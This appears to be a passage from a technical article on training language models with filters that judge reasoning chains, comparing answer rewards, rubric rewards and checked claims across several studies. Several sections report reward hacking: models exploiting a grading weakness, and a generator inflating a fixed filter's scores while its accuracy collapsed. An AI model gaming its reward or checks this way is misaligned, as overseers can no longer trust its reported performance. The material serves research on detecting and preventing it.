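Accepting an invalid chain that reaches the right answer does no harm when a system only has to answer one question, but it does harm if the chain is later used to train the generator. A model trained on the 16/64 solution learns to cancel digits, and will then simplify 26/64 to 2/4. So even people who care only about answers benefit from a filter that judges reasoning, because what it rejects affects how the generator answers new questions.

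### Two ways to train with a filter

The simpler way is filtered self-training:

1. The generator writes several solutions to each training question.
2. A program discards the solutions with wrong answers.
3. The filter discards the remaining solutions whose chains it judges invalid.
4. The generator trains on what is left, learning to predict the text of each solution token by token. The cycle can then start again with the improved generator.

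Many systems skip step 3. Without it, about four in five of the solutions kept would have invalid chains, at the rates Kawabata and Sugawara found for Llama-2 on StrategyQA.

The other way is reinforcement learning, in which the filter's score becomes a reward. In a common method called GRPO, the generator writes a group of solutions to the same question, and each solution i gets a reward Rᵢ. Its advantage is

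Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Reinforcement learning makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four of eight solutions reach the right answer, one of them through an invalid chain. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, all four get an advantage of +1. If the reward also requires the filter to accept the chain, the three valid solutions get +1.29 and the invalid one gets −0.77. Training then makes the invalid chain less likely, whereas self-training can only leave it out of the training data.

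### How much do faulty examples matter?

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning chains that reached right answers as training data. They collected solutions from Qwen2.5-32B before, during and after reinforcement learning with answer rewards. A smaller model classified each chain as correct or incorrect. The team then fine-tuned separate fresh copies of the original model on the correct chains, the incorrect chains, and all of the chains.

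Copies of the model trained on solutions from later in its training generally got more AIME problems right, even when the judge had faulted the chains in those solutions. A copy trained on the finished model's solutions got about as many right as the finished model. One faulty step evidently doesn't make a chain worthless as an example, perhaps because most of the other steps are sound. But the measure was final answers, which are weaker evidence of whether the copies also learned the faults.

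A small number of bad examples can still do damage. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one study, 1.2% of the examples used for fine-tuning exploited a weakness in how a program was graded. Two of the six models trained on these examples began to do the same within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Selecting the examples by true performance removed the problem. Ordinary invalid chains may do less damage, because skipping a justification is less drastic than exploiting a weakness in grading.

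### Rewarding sound reasoning in mathematics

In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B on about 9,000 mathematics problems, with the same settings except for the reward. One copy got 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other got the score from their rubric filter, which marks each solution against a guide for that problem.

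The team then gave each model 1,024 tries per problem and measured the share of problems for which at least one solution had a right answer and verified reasoning. On AIME 2024, this share rose from 26.7% with answer rewards to 62.6% with rubric rewards. The competition has only 30 problems, so the shares correspond to about 8 and about 19 problems.

The published gaps between the two ways of scoring imply that the share of problems with at least one right answer, whatever the reasoning, also rose, from about 58% to about 84%. Penalising invalid chains may have contributed by improving the generator, which screening finished answers can't do.

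The gain probably has other causes too. The rubric filter gives partial marks to wrong answers that contain some sound work, which helps on problems the generator almost never solves. Its marks also draw on the knowledge of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the rubrics. An answer reward has neither advantage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of penalising invalid chains.

As described earlier, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and harmless slips rose from 67 to 118. Neglected preconditions also fell, from 232 to 113, as did unverified assumptions, from 213 to 167. The solutions also got longer. Mang and colleagues argue that the model wasn't simply padding them to earn marks, because longer solutions were less likely to pass verification (correlation −0.24). This is weak evidence, since harder problems tend to produce both longer solutions and more mistakes.

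Gemini was also the verifier, so it graded the rubric-trained model, which had learned from a filter that imitates Gemini. A comparison with human labels found no sign that Gemini favoured this model, but the number of tries could also inflate the scores. In the check against people described earlier, Gemini passed 9 of 304 invalid chains, or about 3%. If a model wrote 100 invalid chains with the right answer to a problem, and Gemini's mistakes were independent, at least one would pass 95% of the time. The mistakes probably cluster, which would lower that figure, but both models' verified scores are still more likely to be too high than too low.

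### Do answer rewards improve reasoning on their own?

Rewarding only the final answer gives an invalid chain full credit when its answer is right. This could still improve reasoning, because sound chains reach the right answer more often. Two recent papers seem to disagree about whether it does.

Wen and colleagues wanted to explain why a model trained with answer rewards usually gets more problems right on the first try than the original model, yet the original often catches up or overtakes it when both get hundreds of tries. Yue and colleagues had concluded that such training only makes the model more likely to choose solutions it could already find.

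Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the original model's late successes were guesses. The usual measure, Pass@K (pass@N in the previous section), counts only right answers. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, also requires a correct chain. If a model writes G solutions to a problem, and D of them have both a right answer and a correct chain, then

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Suppose four of ten solutions have the right answer but only one of those has a correct chain. With five tries, Pass@5 is 98% and CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

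They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with answer rewards on 17,000 mathematics problems. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the original model caught up on Pass@K, but the trained model stayed well ahead on CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 tries. The gap was smaller on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC 2023. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the trained model was no better. In programming, where running the code makes a lucky guess much less likely, a different model improved on ordinary Pass@K as well.

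An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each chain several times. The trained model scored higher whether a chain had to pass every check, most of them or only one. But Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may instead have learned to write chains in which this judge couldn't find errors. The judge wasn't used in training, so training didn't directly reward this. However, Zhou and colleagues found that filters tend to miss more of a stronger generator's mistakes, which would exaggerate the improvement.

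#### Why it might work, and where it stops

Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. As before, v is the share of chains that are valid and g the chance that an invalid chain ends in the right answer. Let a be the same chance for a valid chain. With large groups, an answer reward gives these average advantages:

- valid chains: (1 − v)(a − g)/σ
- invalid chains: −v(a − g)/σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as a is greater than g, training favours valid chains on average.

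However, the average for invalid chains combines those with wrong answers, which training discourages, and those with right answers, which it reinforces exactly as much as valid chains. On StrategyQA, 59% of Llama-2's chains reached right answers: 11% were valid and 48% were invalid. If training made every right-answer chain more likely by the same factor, the valid share would rise to 19% as the wrong answers disappeared, but no higher.

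Training can do better than this when a shortcut that works on one question fails on others. Cancelling the 6s earns a reward for 16/64 but not for 26/64, so training on varied questions should favour the valid method.

The training records are consistent with both effects. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, valid chains became more common among right answers from early on. After 400 steps, the model got nearly every answer right on most of the training questions, but on the median question only about 70% of the right answers had valid chains. Once every solution in a group has the right answer, every advantage is zero, so an answer reward can't remove the remaining faults. The 2025 version of Wen and colleagues' paper adds that on hard questions, right answers increased faster than the share of them with valid chains.

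The theory also depends on its assumption. Wen and colleagues accept that a model may start with false beliefs that happen to produce right answers, and that training could then reinforce them. The theorem does not guarantee that better reasoning on the training questions will carry over to new ones.

#### Chains that the model doesn't need

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured different properties. The first, causal importance, is how much the answer depends on the chain. They cut the chain off after each token k and find the probability pₖ that the model would give its final answer at that point. With T tokens in the full chain,

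causal importance = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A model that is already 90% sure of its answer before it writes anything, and still 90% sure at the end, will score close to zero.

The second property, sufficiency, is whether someone could work out the answer from the chain alone. The team removes the final answer from the chain and has another model, GPT-4o mini, answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The chain scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

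When Qwen2.5-3B was trained with answer rewards on 40 tasks, including geometry, small puzzles and matrix manipulation, causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which suggests that the answer was largely fixed before the model wrote the chain.

Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer without a chain. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, this worked about as well as training with chains (5 percentage points better on average), but on tasks where either measure had ended up high, training with chains did 18 points better. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Rewarding answers seems to shape the chain mainly when the model needs the chain to get the answer.

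#### Comparing the two results

| | Wen and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they measure | Whether the chain is correct | Whether the answer depends on the chain, and whether the chain is enough to recover it |
| Main model | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Main tasks | Competition mathematics | 40 varied tasks, many of them puzzles |
| Result of answer rewards | More correct chains on the hardest sets | Lower scores on nearly half the tasks |

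The results don't contradict each other, because neither of Yu and colleagues' measures tests validity. Cancelling the 6s could score well on both if the model relied on it and described it clearly enough for a reader to reach 1/4. A valid chain would score near zero on causal importance if the model already knew the answer. It could also fail on sufficiency just by leaving out numbers that appear in the question.

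Wen and colleagues' results are evidence that rewarding correct answers can make reasoning sounder on hard mathematics problems. Yu and colleagues' results give reason not to assume that this happens everywhere, or that the reasoning chain from a model trained this way produced its answer.

Yu and colleagues also found two remedies. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, they first fine-tuned the model on chains written by OpenAI's o3-mini. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Even two or eight examples helped. The second remedy was to add either measure to the answer reward, which improved both measures and left accuracy about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score just by repeating the question in the chain, but the gains remained when the team used a stricter version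 of the measure that removes such repetition.

### Checking claims against known facts

Where a program can check individual claims, a learned filter may not be necessary. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, call this approach verifiable process supervision and test it mainly on chess. They first teach the model to write its analysis in a fixed format. For each candidate move, it states such things as whether the move captures a piece, how play might continue and what the chance of winning would be. A program extracts these claims and compares them with the rules and with the analysis of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. The reward is

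R = format reward + answer reward + λ(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K),

where each r is the score for one type of claim, the weights w add up to 1, and λ sets how much the reasoning counts. During training, the weights shift towards the types of claim that the model still gets wrong.

In the table, "consistent" means that the move the model recommends is the one to which it gave the highest chance of winning.

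| Model | Training | Best move found | Average error in stated chance of winning | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Format only | 21% | 31 points | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | Format, then answer reward | 53% | 45 points | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B | Format, then checked claims | 54% | 22 points | 98% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Format only | 22% | 35 points | 98% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Format, then answer reward | 54% | 73 points | 31% |
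| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Format, then checked claims | 55% | 29 points | 99% |

Rewarding the answer more than doubled the share of best moves but made the analysis worse. After this training, the Llama model contradicted its own figures in 69% of positions. A model that always stated a 50% chance of winning could never be off by more than 50 points. Checking the claims kept the gain in moves and improved the analysis.

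The reward covers the same claims that the table measures, so some improvement was to be expected. Kim and colleagues also had three other language models rate the written analysis for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. At equal accuracy, Qwen scored 3.4 out of 5 when trained with checked claims and 2.6 when trained with answer rewards, while Llama scored 3.3 and 2.3. This comparison is less controlled, because the models trained with answer rewards hadn't learned the fixed format first.

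The pattern was similar on GSM8K with a much smaller model. Rewarding answers after format training raised accuracy from 45% to 76%, but the share of solutions whose final answer matched their own conclusion fell from 82% to 62%. With checked claims, accuracy was also 76%, the final answer matched the conclusion in 89% of solutions, and 91% of the arithmetic was correct, up from 64% after format training.

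However, the face-mask solution that counts "2 days in a day" would probably earn a full reward too, because its multiplication and its answer are both correct. This method can teach a model to make true claims of the types the program checks, but a filter or a human reader still needs to check other claims.

### Training against a fixed filter

A learned filter is most reliable on chains like those it was trained on. Reinforcement learning changes the generator's chains and favours those the filter scores highly, including faulty ones that it scores highly by mistake. A fixed filter therefore tends to become less reliable as training goes on.

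In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) used Zhang and colleagues' 7B step-scoring model, one of the better filters in the ProcessBench comparison, to reward reasoning. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with the product of the step scores as its only reward, the filter's score rose quickly but correctness didn't. The trained model got 31% of GSM8K answers right, compared with 71% for a model trained with answer rewards. The larger Qwen2.5-7B was hardly affected (92.0% against 92.3%), so this collapse doesn't always happen.

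In a test where the 1.5B model got fewer than 2% of answers right, the filter used to train it gave its solutions an average score of 0.51, while a second filter, trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels, gave them 0.03. Scoring solutions with a filter that wasn't used to train the model can help show when the training filter's scores are too high, although the second filter has weaknesses of its own.

According to Gupta and Joshi, the type of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, but wrong acceptances can stop or reverse progress if the generator can learn to produce them at will, sometimes even when they are rare at first. A low error rate before training is therefore weak evidence that training will go well. Mang and colleagues also warn that their fixed rubric filter may undervalue new but valid kinds of reasoning as the generator improves.

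#### Keeping the answer check

One remedy is to combine the filter with an answer check. Agrawal, Liu and Huang use the answer reward when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and use the step scores only when every answer is wrong. With this rule, the 1.5B model got 72% of GSM8K answers right. On the AMC problems it scored 28%, versus 15% with answer rewards alone.

This rule protects the final answer, but it doesn't address right answers with invalid chains, because when a group contains one, the answer reward applies and the chain gets full credit. Requiring both a right answer and a chain the filter accepts would address this, and a wrong answer would earn nothing, however high its filter score. Lai and colleagues had some success with a similar reward for judges. The generator could still benefit from right answers whose invalid chains the filter accepts, so the filter would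 need monitoring.

#### Retraining the filter

Another remedy is to retrain the filter on the generator's new chains. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a small simulation without a language model. The reward model was accurate at first but became less so as the system it was training changed, and the true reward rose and then fell. Retraining the reward model restored progress, and after three rounds the system was close to the best possible result.

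*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) treats the generator's new outputs as a source of hard examples, because a generator optimized for high scores tends to find the reward model's weaknesses. *RLAnything* (2026) trains a step-scoring model alongside the generator. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a system that updates its rubric criteria as the generator improves.

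Retraining the filter requires new labels for as long as the generator keeps changing. Labeling chains by checking their final answers against the answer key takes little work, but the filter would again learn to accept right answers with invalid chains, which may be more common by then.

Little evidence yet shows which remedy works best. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against wrong acceptances that a model could exploit during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a generator, 44 used a Qwen model.
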